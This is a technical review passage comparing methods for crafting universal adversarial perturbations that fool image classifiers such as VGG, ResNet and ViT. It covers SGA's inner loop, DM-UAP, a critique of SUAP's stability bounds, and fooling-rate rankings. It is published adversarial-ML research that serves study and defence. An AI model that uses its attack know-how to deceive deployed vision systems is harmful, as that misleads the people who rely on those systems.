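A perturbation can do badly on new images because the gradient steps found a weak $v$, which fails on the crafting images too, or a $v$ that works on the crafting images and little else. The three-image example shows how the second case can happen. With the images in the order A, C, B, the original algorithm ended at $(1.020, 0.918)$, which fools all three. Suppose two new images resemble A and C, but their boundaries are 0.05 further away, so $v$ fools them when $v_1 > 1.05$ and $v_2 > 0.95$. The vector $(1.020, 0.918)$ fools neither of them, while $(1.1, 1.0)$ fools both and is within the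 same budget. Both vectors have a 100% fooling rate on the crafting images, so that rate can't be used to tell which is better.

### Signed steps that cancel

Liu and colleagues trace much of the weakness to SPGD's sign operation, which discards the size of each gradient entry before the batches are combined. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss with two successive batch gradients, of which they show four entries:

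| | Pixel value 1 | Pixel value 2 | Pixel value 3 | Pixel value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second batch gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Signs taken first, then added | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients added first, then signed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SPGD leaves the first and fourth pixel values unchanged, even though they have by far the largest gradients. It reduces each gradient to its sign, so a gradient of −0.01 cancels one of 1.00.

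The average of the two gradients is $(0.495, 0.06, 0.175, 0.345)$. To a linear approximation, moving $v$ by $(0, 2, 2, 0)$ raises the average loss of the two batches by only $0.12 + 0.35 = 0.47$, while moving it by $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, a step half as large in the maximum norm, raises it by 1.075.

Liu and colleagues call this effect "gradient vanishing", though the term usually refers to a different problem, in which gradients shrink as they pass back through many layers of a network.

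Momentum partly fixes this because it adds up gradients before taking the sign. With a decay factor of 0.9, the first step in the example is still $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$, but the running sum at the second step is $(0.991, 0.11, 0.345, 0.62)$, whose signs are all positive. The total is $(0, 2, 2, 2)$, so momentum corrects the fourth pixel value but not the first, because it can only use gradients that have already been computed.

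Gradients from different images would conflict even without the sign operation. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which deals with universal perturbations under extra constraints, reports that the original DeepFool-based algorithm also oscillates because gradients from different samples often conflict. Taking signs makes the conflict more harmful by letting weak gradients cancel strong ones.

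### How often a batch gets the sign wrong

A simple model shows how the harm depends on batch size. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient varies between images like a normal random variable whose standard deviation is ten times its mean. The average over $B$ images has a standard deviation $\sqrt{B}$ times smaller, so its sign is wrong with probability

$$q = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{B}/10\right),$$

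where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With signed steps of one unit, the pixel value of $v$ does a random walk between −10 and 10. In the long run it spends $q/(1-q)$ times as long at any value as at the next value closer to the correct limit. The table applies this to SPGD's standard run of 20 passes over 10,000 images.

| Batch size | Steps with the wrong sign | Number of steps | Average pixel value (best: 10) |
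|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 200,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 38% | 20,000 | 8.5 |
| 250 | 6% | 800 | 9.9 |
| 5,000 | almost none | 40 | 10 |

With batches of one image, half of the budget goes unused on average, and more steps would not help because the walk has already settled into its long-run pattern. Batches of 250 nearly solve the problem for this pixel value, but not for weaker signals. If the standard deviation is a hundred times the mean, the sign computed from a batch of 250 is still wrong 44% of the time.

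Measurements by Liu and colleagues agree with this part of the explanation. They ran SPGD with different batch sizes and plotted the cosine similarity between successive gradients. As batch size increased, the gradient directions became more stable, SPGD applied the sign operation far less often, and the average fooling rate over five networks rose.

### The trouble with very large batches

When the batches became too large, the average fooling rate fell again. Liu and colleagues explain this with an idea from neural network training, where training with large batches tends to settle in sharp minima, points at which a small change in the data or the weights raises the loss a lot. A sharp optimum for $v$ is a perturbation whose average loss is high on the crafting images but drops quickly when the images change a little. The vector $(1.020, 0.918)$ in the three-image example has this weakness.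 The noise in small batches can push $v$ out of such optima before it settles.

A simpler possible cause of the drop is that runs with very large batches may end too early. If every run makes 20 passes, a batch of 5,000 allows only 40 steps and a batch of 10,000 only 20. A pixel value that first moves in the wrong direction and reaches −10 needs 20 steps to get to 10. Separating this effect from sharpness would require an experiment with a fixed number of steps. The fooling rate in the plot is also an average over five networks, so it partly reflects how networks differ.

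There is some direct evidence from outside universal attacks that flat optima help. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies attacks on single images that must work on networks the attacker has never seen. Its method penalizes sharpness, and experiments with and without the penalty support the claim that flat minima transfer better. The result is suggestive for universal perturbations because a new network and a new image both shift the decision boundaries that $v$ has to cross, but it does not measure transfer to new images on a fixed network.

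### Stochastic gradient aggregation, step by step

Liu and colleagues want the stable direction of a large batch and the exploratory noise of small ones. Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), replaces each SPGD step with an inner loop:

1. Take a batch of 250 crafting images. Make a temporary copy $v'$ of the current perturbation and set a running sum $G$ to zero.
2. Draw a small random batch from the 250 and compute its average loss gradient at $x + v'$.
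3. Add this gradient, unsigned, to $G$.
4. Move $v'$ by one signed step along the same gradient and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $M$ times.
6. Throw $v'$ away, and update the real perturbation with a single signed step, $v \leftarrow P_{\infty,\varepsilon}(v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G))$.

If the two gradients in the earlier table came from an inner loop with $M = 2$, the temporary copy would move by $(0, 2, 2, 0)$, as in SPGD. But $G$ would be $(0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69)$, and the real perturbation would move by $(1, 1, 1, 1)$.

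The method depends on $v'$ moving during the inner loop. If $v'$ stayed at $v$, the sum of the small-batch gradients would be an ordinary large-batch gradient, up to the randomness of which images the loop draws. Because $v'$ moves, $G$ combines gradients from many points, and a direction that raises the loss at only one of them has little influence. These points can be far from $v$. On VGG-16 the inner loop takes 100 steps of one unit, and ten are enough to move a pixel value from zero to its limit, so $v'$ can travel across the whole permitted cube.

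The inner batch size is one image for AlexNet, two for GoogLeNet, and ten for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The inner loop processes each of the 250 images twice on average for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and four times for the others. An SGA update on VGG-16 therefore uses 1,000 image gradients, compared with 250 for an SPGD update. Both methods update $v$ 800 times in a full run.

### Is the gain more than extra computation?

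Liu and colleagues tested this by changing step 6 to keep $v'$ as the new perturbation instead of discarding it. This version computes the same number of gradients but takes the sign of the gradient after every small batch, so it amounts to SPGD with small batches and more passes. It did markedly worse than summing the gradients for perturbations computed on VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, so extra gradients alone don't produce the gain.

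The comparison also omits SPGD with the usual batches of 250 and four times as many passes. Under the random-walk model, wrong signs would hurt this version far less than the one with small batches. The test shows that adding gradients before taking signs is better, but not how much of SGA's advantage a longer run of ordinary SPGD would recover.

Two more tests on VGG-16 varied the inner loop. Among inner batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20 images, 10 gave the highest fooling rate. The rate also peaked when the loop used each image four times. So the inner loop has a batch-size trade-off too. All these fooling rates are averages over five networks, including the one used to produce the perturbation, so the best settings for fooling that network alone may be different.

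The benefit is largest when images are scarce. Liu and colleagues crafted perturbations from 500 random training images and tested them on the network that produced them:

| Network | SPGD, 500 images | SGA, 500 images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.4% | 94.0% | 1.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.7% | 68.3% | 26.7 |
| VGG-16 | 81.7% | 89.8% | 8.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.7% | 88.7% | 13.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 28.7 |
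| Average | 63.0% | 78.6% | 15.6 |

With 10,000 images and the same loss, the gain on the crafting network is at most 4.6 points, and there is none on GoogLeNet. In a separate experiment on VGG-16 by Liu and colleagues, SGA beat SPGD at every crafting-set size tested, and neither method improved with more images beyond a certain size.

The 500-image results don't fit the sign-cancelling explanation very well. A batch of 250 is half of the crafting set, so successive batches give similar gradients unless $v$ has moved. SPGD should therefore have had relatively few wrong signs, but SGA's gain was larger than with 10,000 images. The gain more likely comes from the inner loop, which explores other points and computes more gradients. If the runs kept to 20 passes, SPGD made only 40 steps on these 500 images, which may have been too few.

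SGA is slower than SPGD. Liu and colleagues report in a separate *Supplementary* (2023) that computing a perturbation for VGG-16 took 73 minutes with SGA and 25 minutes with SPGD. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured a similar ratio.

### Varying the network and the images

AT-UAP looks for a perturbation that still works after each crafting image has moved away from its boundary. In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues extended this idea to the network itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that an attack on a fixed copy of the network and a fixed set of images does not make full use of either. Their method, DM-UAP, changes both while it optimises $v$. In outline, the problem is

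$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \min_{w'}\ \min_{x'}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_{w'}(x'_i + v,\, y_i),$$

where $w'$ stands for the network's weights, $x'_i$ for a version of image $i$, and $\ell_{w'}$ for the loss under those weights. The two minimisations adjust the weights and the images so that the network classifies the perturbed images as well as possible. The maximisation then improves $v$ against this harder opponent. Both searches have to stay near their starting points, because success against a completely different network or image would not carry over to the original.

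The effect of each minimisation can be calculated directly when the boundary is flat. Let the score $w \cdot (x + v) + b$ be positive for the original label. Moving the image by up to $r$ can raise this score by at most $r\|w\|_2$, so $v$ has to carry the image $r$ further to fool the network. In the three-image example, the conditions for A and C become $v_1 > 1 + r$ and $v_2 > 0.9 + r$. The largest $r$ that any $v$ of norm 1.5 can overcome is about 0.109, at $v = (1.109, 1.009)$. This $v$ also fools the two new images that $(1.020, 0.918)$ failed to fool.

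If the weight vector can change by up to $\rho$, the best change adds $\rho\,\|x+v\|_2$ to the score, which is equivalent to moving the boundary away by $\|x+v\|_2 \cdot \rho/\|w\|_2$. A typical ImageNet image has a norm of about 50,000 units, so a 0.1% weight change could move a flat boundary by 50 units. The random-noise estimate puts the nearest boundary at about that distance from a typical image. In this linear case, then, even tiny weight changes can make the problem much harder.

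If the changes to the weights and images that work against $v$ are too large from the start, no $v$ makes progress. DM-UAP therefore uses a curriculum, which moves from easy to hard tasks. The natural way to do this is to allow only small changes at first, and larger ones as $v$ improves.

With 500 crafting images, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that DM-UAP's average fooling rate is 12.1 points above that of the previous best method. DM-UAP averaged 92.3% on the crafting networks, which would put the previous best at about 80%, close to the 78.6% that Liu and colleagues report for SGA. DM-UAP's lead over AT-UAP is only 5.7 points. AT-UAP changes the images but not the weights, and it achieves most of DM-UAP's improvement over SPGD. This suggests that strengthening the images matters more than varying the weights on the crafting network, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

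### A theory of the gap between old and new images

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, try to explain the weakening mathematically. They define a "transferability gap", the expected difference between the average loss on the crafting images and the average loss on new images:

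$$\tau = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(x_i + v,\, y_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell(x+v,\, y)\right]\right|.$$

The gap mainly concerns transfer to new images on the same network, despite its name. An added term accounts for attackers who craft the perturbation on a substitute network with the same architecture, and it grows with the distance between the two networks' weights.

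To bound the gap, they borrow an argument from learning theory about what happens when one image is swapped. Let $v$ be the perturbation from images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $v^{(i)}$ be the one from the same set with $x_i$ replaced by a fresh image. Then $x_i$ is a new image as far as $v^{(i)}$ is concerned, so on average the loss of $v^{(i)}$ on $x_i$ equals the loss on new images. The gap is therefore the average of $\ell(x_i + v) - \ell(x_i + v^{(i)})$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, this gives

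$$\tau \le L \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|v - v^{(i)}\|_2\right].$$

Learning theorists call an algorithm stable if its output barely changes when one of its input images changes. A stable algorithm must perform similarly on old and new images, but a small gap between the two doesn't make the attack strong. For example, an algorithm that always returned $v = 0$ would have no gap, because it would fool the classifier on no images, old or new.

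### Do earlier methods clip the perturbation to valid pixels?

The next step in the theory is a criticism of earlier algorithms. A perturbed image has to stay in the valid pixel range, so each image $x$ has its own set $K_x$ of permitted perturbations, which are within the budget and keep $x + v$ valid. Jin and colleagues describe the earlier methods as clipping $v$ to the set of whichever image they are processing:

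$$v_{t+1} = \Pi_{x_t}\!\left(v_t + \text{step}_t\right),$$

where $\Pi_{x_t}$ is the clipping to $K_{x_t}$. Their first theorem states that if $v_t$ converges, its limit lies in the intersection of the sets of all the crafting images. The reason is simple. Each image comes up again in every pass, and just after its turn $v$ is in its set. If $v$ settles down, the point where it settles must be in every set.

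The intersection of the changes allowed for each crafting image can be tiny. If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, it can't be darkened in the first or brightened in the second, so the only change allowed in both is zero. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods lose much of their strength.

The published pseudocode doesn't support the description. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues only project $v$ onto the norm ball. Shafahi and colleagues do the same after each gradient step, and the clipping in SGA also only enforces the budget. A program may clip the perturbed image $x + v$ before passing it to the network, but this leaves $v$ unchanged for the next image. Jin and colleagues write the attack's objective this way, allowing any $v$ within the budget and clipping $x + v$ separately for each image. Their recursion would instead fit a program that clips $x + v$ to the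 valid range and then subtracts $x$ to get the new $v$.

The two kinds of clipping behave very differently. Suppose a pixel is black in one crafting image, grey in a second and white in a third, the budget is 10, each step is one unit, and every gradient is positive.

| After processing | $v$ clipped to each image's range | $v$ projected onto the budget only |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 1 | 1 |
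| Grey image | 2 | 2 |
| White image | 0 | 3 |
| Black image, second pass | 1 | 4 |
| After many passes | repeats 1, 2, 0 | 10 |

With projection onto the budget only, $v$ reaches 10 and stays there. The white image doesn't change at that pixel, and the other two change by the full 10. With clipping to each image's range, the white image resets $v$ to zero at that pixel in every pass. The concern therefore applies to code that clips $v$ image by image, and removing that clipping fixes it.

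The measured results also contradict the claim that the methods end up in the intersection. Pixels in the middle of MNIST images are black in some images and white or nearly white in others, so the intersection allows almost no change there. Yet Shafahi and colleagues lowered accuracy on MNIST to 5.7% with gradient steps. On ImageNet, SPGD fools more than 90% of images using a perturbation crafted on 10,000 photographs, which surely include very dark and very bright values at nearly every position.

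### Do the earlier methods converge?

The theorem also assumes that $v$ converges, which is doubtful for SPGD. A sequence can converge only if its steps shrink to zero, but a signed step always has the same length. A pixel value can settle only at a clipping limit, where clipping cancels every further step. Any pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign keeps moving by a whole unit. In the table above, the version that clips to each image's range doesn't converge either. It cycles through 1, 2 and 0 forever, and only 0 is in the intersection.

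The original algorithm can stop changing $v$ for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. It skips every image that $v$ already fools, without taking a step or clipping. The run can therefore end with a $v$ that lies outside the sets of many crafting images. Taking smaller steps in a gradient method would bring the assumption closer to being true.

### The averaged constraint

Jin and colleagues propose replacing the changing sets with one fixed set. For every pixel value, they average the lowest permitted change and the highest permitted change separately over all images, and $v$ must lie between the two averages. Suppose a pixel value is white in 5% of photographs and mid-grey in the rest. Its upper limit is 10 for the grey images and 0 for the white ones, so the average upper limit is 9.5.

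This set is much larger than the intersection, which would allow no positive change. But it is smaller than the set allowed by the ordinary budget of 10, which the published versions of the earlier methods use, so the averaged constraint restricts $v$ more than those versions do.

Their next result bounds how much an image clips a $v$ from the averaged set. For a single pixel value, the probability that clipping removes at least $\varrho$ is at most

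$$e^{-2\varrho^2/\varepsilon^2}.$$

Clipping can never remove more than $\varepsilon$, since a change of zero is always permitted and $v$ starts at most $\varepsilon$ away from it. With $\varepsilon = 10$ units, the bound on the probability of losing at least 2.5 units is 88%. It is 61% for 5 units and 13.5% for all 10. The bound falls to 5% only at $\varrho = 12.2$ units, where the true probability is zero. The formula is correct for one pixel value but gives almost no information.

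A second theorem applies the same bound to the whole perturbation, where it fails. In one counterexample, images have 100 pixel values, each independently white with probability 1% and grey otherwise. If every entry of $v$ is $0.99\,\varepsilon$, the largest change the averaged constraint allows, any white pixel value loses the full $0.99\,\varepsilon$. The probability that an image has at least one white value is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, whereas the bound gives 14%. The bound fails whether the loss is measured by its largest entry or by its $L_2$ norm, which is never smaller. With 150,528 pixel values, losses at many positions add up, so the error would be far greater. Extending the result from one pixel value to all of them would require the bound to account for their number, which it does not.

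### Noise and the final bound

The proposed algorithm, SUAP, combines the fixed constraint with random noise. Each step adds a multiple $\eta$ of the raw gradient and a Gaussian random vector, then projects the result onto the averaged set:

$$v_{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(v_k + \eta\,\nabla_v \ell(x_k + v_k,\, y_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;W_k\right).$$

A larger $\beta$ means less noise. Jin and colleagues' proof compares two runs by mirroring the noise of one along the line that connects them, so the distance between them fluctuates at random and has a chance of reaching zero. They give the intuition that two runs with the same noise will probably stay similar, but identical noise can't bring the runs together by itself because it cancels in the difference between them.

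The final result bounds the expected change in $v$ when one image is swapped, including the factor $L$. After $k$ steps it is

$$L\left(2\min\left\{2\sqrt{\sqrt{d}\,\eta\,\varepsilon\left(L + \tfrac{\sqrt d}{2\beta\varepsilon}\right)}\left(1+\sqrt{2k+1}\right),\ 2\varepsilon\sqrt d\right\} + \frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt d}{c}\,e^{-a\eta k}\right) + 2\varrho,$$

with constants $a$ and $c$. The exponential term falls as the run proceeds, while the first grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ until it reaches its ceiling.

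For an ImageNet-sized input that ceiling is very high. On the pixel scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 10/255 and $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so $2\varepsilon\sqrt d \approx 30.4$ and the ceiling on the first term is $60.9\,L$. Two perturbations within the budget can never be more than 30.4 apart, whatever the algorithm, so a bound of $30.4\,L$, half the proved ceiling, follows directly from the budget.

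It can be smaller only if the run is short or the steps are tiny. Leaving out the noise and the last two terms, all of which only increase the bound, it beats $30.4\,L$ when

$$\eta L\left(1 + \sqrt{2k+1}\right)^2 < \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{4}.$$

Each gradient step has length at most $\eta L$, and the squared bracket is greater than $2k$, so the combined length of all $k$ gradient steps is less than $\varepsilon\sqrt d/8$. A perturbation that uses the whole budget has length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The bound is therefore informative only when the gradients move $v$ less than an eighth of that distance, but the attack gets its strength from the gradients.

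The value of $L$ loosens the bound further. On CaffeNet, the average DeepFool distance from an image to its nearest boundary was 135 units, or 0.53 on the 0–1 scale. Over that distance, the loss for a confidently classified image has to rise from nearly 0 to at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so $L$ is at least 1.3. The final bound is then about 80, although the clipped cross-entropy never exceeds 9.

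The bound also depends on the size of the crafting set in the wrong way. In stability arguments, the gap usually shrinks as the set grows, because one image among 10,000 has less influence than one among 500. Here, the term that dominates late in the run doesn't contain $n$, and the rate $a$ is proportional to $1/n^2$, so additional images slow the exponential decay. The theory can't explain why SPGD does much better with 10,000 images than with 500.

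Jin and colleagues report that the gap they measured for SUAP follows the predicted curve. Their experiments are in an appendix, and the main text gives no fooling rates, so the theory is not yet a reason to prefer SUAP to SGA, AT-UAP or DM-UAP. The gap is easy to measure by testing $v$ on both the crafting images and new ones, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in 2016.

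## Which method fools its own network most often?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues published their SGA method along with a table ranking methods by white-box fooling rate, which is measured on the network used to compute the perturbation. The rates are for ImageNet with a maximum-norm budget of 10. Two of the methods, NAG and GAP, train a second network to produce perturbations. Later papers have reprinted many of the table's rows.

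| Method | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average | Networks in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | – | – | 56.00% | 2 |
| GAP | 82.70% | – | 82.17% | 3 |
| Original algorithm | 78.90% | 84.00% | 82.46% | 5 |
| NAG | 90.37% | 87.24% | 87.08% | 5 |
| DF-UAP | 88.94% | 90.08% | 92.89% | 5 |
| Cos-UAP | 90.50% | 90.20% | 94.20% | 5 |
| AT-UAP | 90.82% | 91.52% | 94.88% | 5 |
| SGA | 92.12% | 94.04% | 95.93% | 5 |

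The last four methods all take gradient steps on a loss, and their averages lie within about 3 points of each other. The original algorithm is more than 10 points below the weakest of them. GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are the hardest of the five networks for these four methods to fool, and SGA's lead over AT-UAP is largest on those two, at 1.3 and 2.5 points. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, the lead is less than one point.

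### What the ranking mixes together

Liu and colleagues ran only their own method for this table and took the other figures from earlier papers. They also entered their method in its strongest form. The SGA row matches, network by network, the results they give elsewhere for SGA with momentum. The table leaves out SPGD, although they ran it with and without momentum on the same five networks. Their own runs average as follows:

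| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 95.9% |

SPGD with momentum would therefore have ranked second, 0.8 points behind SGA and ahead of AT-UAP. Momentum adds almost no computation, whereas SGA's inner loop adds a lot.

The averages also cover different networks. GAP's average covers only GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks, and on those three it is 3.8 points higher than the original algorithm's 78.3%. GAP appears slightly worse overall because the original algorithm's average includes other networks.

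The singular-vector row is the least comparable because its two entries, 52% for VGG-16 and 60% for VGG-19, come from 64 crafting images, while the original algorithm and SGA used 10,000. More images would not have moved the method up the table, since Khrulkov and Oseledets found that its fooling rate levels off near 63%.

The 93.3% listed for the original algorithm on AlexNet is the figure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for CaffeNet, a slightly different network. Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm on AlexNet and got 86.5%. Using that figure would lower the algorithm's average from 82.5% to 81.1%.

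Input size, preprocessing and network weights may also differ between the source papers. Two different sets of weights can both be called VGG-16, and cropping a photograph or squeezing it to 224 by 224 pixels can change the network's prediction before anyone adds $v$. These details may matter a great deal for the original algorithm, since three later re-runs on ResNet-152 fell 5 to 27 points short of its published rate.

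The original algorithm's stopping rule may also lower its reported fooling rates. *Fast-UAP* (2019) set the target rate to 100% and ran the algorithm on seven convolutional networks until the fooling rate stopped rising. A variant that accounts for the direction of each DeepFool step then raised the white-box rate by another 6.64% on average. Some of the gap between the DeepFool family and the gradient methods is therefore due to which version the table reports.

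### Do the order and the gaps survive a re-run?

In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues did the broadest re-run under one protocol, testing five earlier methods and their own DM-UAP on the same five networks. They have a stake in DM-UAP's result but not in how the other five rank. The table compares their five-network averages with those from Liu and colleagues' own runs, with SPGD and SGA in their plain forms.

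| Method | Liu and colleagues, 10,000 images | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 10,000 images | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 79.0% | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| GAP | 78.9% | 81.9% | 56.5% |
| SPGD | 92.8% | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 95.3% | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| AT-UAP | – | 94.7% | 86.6% |
| DM-UAP | – | 95.9% | 92.3% |

With 10,000 images, every gradient method in both re-runs still beats the original algorithm by 14 to 27 points. The order of the top methods does change. With 10,000 images AT-UAP and SGA are level, and with 500 images AT-UAP leads by almost 9 points. Most of that lead comes from ResNet-152, where AT-UAP fools the network on 80.5% of images and SGA on 43.0%.

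DM-UAP comes first in both columns, but its lead with 10,000 images depends on which SGA result it is compared with. Its average of 95.92% is almost the same as the 95.93% that Liu and colleagues published for SGA with momentum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list SGA at 94.98% in their main white-box table, which is close to SGA's result without momentum. DM-UAP uses Adam, which includes a form of momentum, so the difference between the two methods may come largely from the optimiser. The lead with 500 images is much larger and harder to explain this way.

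A method's reported fooling rate can vary within one paper by more than the gaps between methods in the ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 90.64% for SGA on GoogLeNet in their main white-box table, but 88.46% in their transfer table for what seems to be the same experiment. The first figure matches the one Liu and colleagues had published for plain SGA.

The two groups' results differ more when the attacker targets two networks at once. Both groups computed perturbations on AlexNet and VGG-16 together by averaging the two losses. Liu and colleagues, who invented SGA, report that plain SPGD then fools AlexNet on 93.8% of images, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 71.0%. For SGA the figures are 94.5% and 82.4%. In the 2025 runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, DM-UAP reaches 91.4%, which is 9 points above their figure for SGA but 3 points below Liu and colleagues' figure. The two groups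 used different batch sizes, 250 and 125, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap for SPGD.

### The cosine and margin losses change places

Cos-UAP and DF-UAP differ mainly in their loss. In the published figures, Cos-UAP leads DF-UAP by about 2 points on VGG-16 and VGG-19. The gap is wider in *Comparative Evaluation*, which tested the losses in a single loop with five passes and Adam. There the cosine loss averaged a fooling rate of 96.1% across VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, compared with 94.2% for cross-entropy and 88.3% for the margin loss. On the two VGG networks, the cosine loss led the margin loss by 8 points.

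The margin loss did much better in a second set of experiments in *Comparative Evaluation*, averaging a 97.9% fooling rate when a generator network learned to produce the perturbation. But that generator produces a different pattern for each input image, so its fooling rates don't belong in a ranking of fixed perturbations.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, found the opposite order on smaller images. They reimplemented both methods in one pipeline because neither had official code. They tested four networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and DF-UAP beat Cos-UAP in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 7.8 points.

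These datasets can't separate strong methods, however, because DF-UAP already comes close to the highest fooling rate that a single dominant label can achieve. A perturbation that makes a network assign every CIFAR-10 image to one class has a fooling rate of about 90%, since about a tenth of the images already had that label. DF-UAP scored between 89.7% and 90.7%. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding rate is 99%, and DF-UAP scored between 98.0% and 98.9%.

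The evidence on ImageNet favours the cosine loss, but the size of its advantage depends on the loop and the crafting images. When *Comparative Evaluation* replaced the ImageNet crafting images with photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the fooling rate fell by half a point with the cosine loss and by almost 11 points with the margin loss.

### Newer convolutional networks and transformers

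The five networks in the usual ranking date from 2012 to 2015. Huang and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones while evaluating their own method, TSC-UAP, which optimises a small square patch and repeats it to fill the image. On a 224-by-224 image, an 8-by-8 grid of tiles reduces the number of values to optimise from 150,528 to 2,352. The table compares plain gradient steps with the best of five tile sizes. Each run used 1,000 crafting images and 20 passes.

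| Network | Plain gradient steps | Best tiled version | Best grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 92.7% | 8 by 8 |
| VGG-19 | 82.4% | 92.9% | 4 by 4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.1% | 85.2% | 8 by 8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 94.1% | 99.2% | 8 by 8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 21.4% | 76.8% | 2 by 2 |

Newer convolutional networks are not always harder to fool. MobileNet-v2, a compact network from 2018, is the easiest in the table, and DenseNet-121 is the hardest of the convolutional ones. The tiled results are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues report the best tile size for each network and appear to have chosen it using the test images. However, the gains are too large for this choice to explain fully, and every grid up to 8 by 8 beat plain steps on all five networks.

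Huang and colleagues again copied the other methods' published figures when they compared them with TSC-UAP on the five older networks. Their table gives AT-UAP a slightly higher fooling rate than TSC-UAP on AlexNet and VGG-19, although they say that TSC-UAP has the highest rate on every network. The table also omits SGA, whose published average is higher than TSC-UAP's 95.2%.

Plain gradient steps fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on only 21.4% of images. Repeating the pattern in a 2-by-2 grid raised this to 76.8%, but a 4-by-4 grid gave only 42.6%. One possible reason is that the network cuts each image into squares 16 pixels wide. The tiles in a 2-by-2 grid are 112 pixels wide, exactly seven squares, so every copy of the pattern lines up with the squares in the same way. Tiles of 56, 28, 14 or 7 pixels don't span a whole number of squares, so their copies line up differently. Huang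 and colleagues did not test this explanation, but sparse singular vectors also produced a grid along the borders of the squares on ViT-B.

Among the other white-box results on transformers, the feature loss has the highest fooling rate, 86% on DeiT-B, while a dense singular vector reaches 31%. No study has compared the feature loss with the tiled method on the same transformer.

The papers compared here give no white-box figure on a transformer for several leading methods. Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed perturbations with SPGD, SGA, AT-UAP and DM-UAP on four transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-S and DeiT-B), but reported only how well these perturbations fooled convolutional networks. They must have had the perturbations needed for the white-box test, so running it would take little extra work. The published tests of the original algorithm also used only convolutional networks.

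*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025), a successor to the singular-vector method, has a similar limitation. It uses no images and chooses $v$ so that the disturbance reaching each linear layer points along the direction that layer stretches most. Yan and Tian describe the results as the best among data-free methods and comparable to some that use images. Their theory assumes that the nonlinear parts of a network never enlarge a disturbance. ReLU units and max pooling satisfy this assumption, so the theory covers AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, but a transformer's attention layers don't satisfy it.

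### Networks with defences

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, affects fooling rates more than a newer architecture does. *Comparative Evaluation* found that convolutional networks trained on maximum-norm adversarial examples resist many kinds of universal perturbation better than ordinary networks do. But it treats these networks as defences unknown to the attacker, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who computes $v$ on the hardened network itself. That attacker would probably do better, but there is no white-box ranking of SGA, AT-UAP and DM-UAP on such networks to show by how much.

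Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested defences that clean the image before the network sees it. With JPEG compression, SPGD still fooled the networks on 67.7% of images on average, SGA on 78.6% and DM-UAP on 80.1%. A stronger defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It lowered the rates to 37.8% for both SPGD and SGA and 39.7% for DM-UAP, so the differences between the methods nearly disappeared. Some of the remaining fooling may come from the cleaning itself, which can be heavy enough to change the network's label for an image even without a perturbation.

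### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The budget is the easiest condition to hold constant, and most papers use 10/255 in the maximum norm. Papers agree less on $L_2$ budgets. Huang and colleagues allow an $L_2$ norm of 40, which on the 0–1 pixel scale they use elsewhere would equal 10,200 on the 0–255 scale, five times the usual 2,000. They may have measured the norm on the normalised values the network receives, which would make the budget much closer to the usual one. Anyone comparing methods also has to report whether each one clips $v$ or rescales it to the full budget.

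The crafting set needs to be the same size for every method, and preferably contain the same images. With the cross-entropy loss, *Comparative Evaluation* fooled ResNet-50 on 91.8% of images using 20,000 crafting images, while Huang and colleagues got 80.3% using 1,000. The number of crafting images may matter more than their classes. Huang and colleagues got 79.0% from 1,000 images of a single class, almost the same as from one image of each class. Any tuning, such as choosing the tile size or layer, needs a set of images separate from the crafting and test sets.

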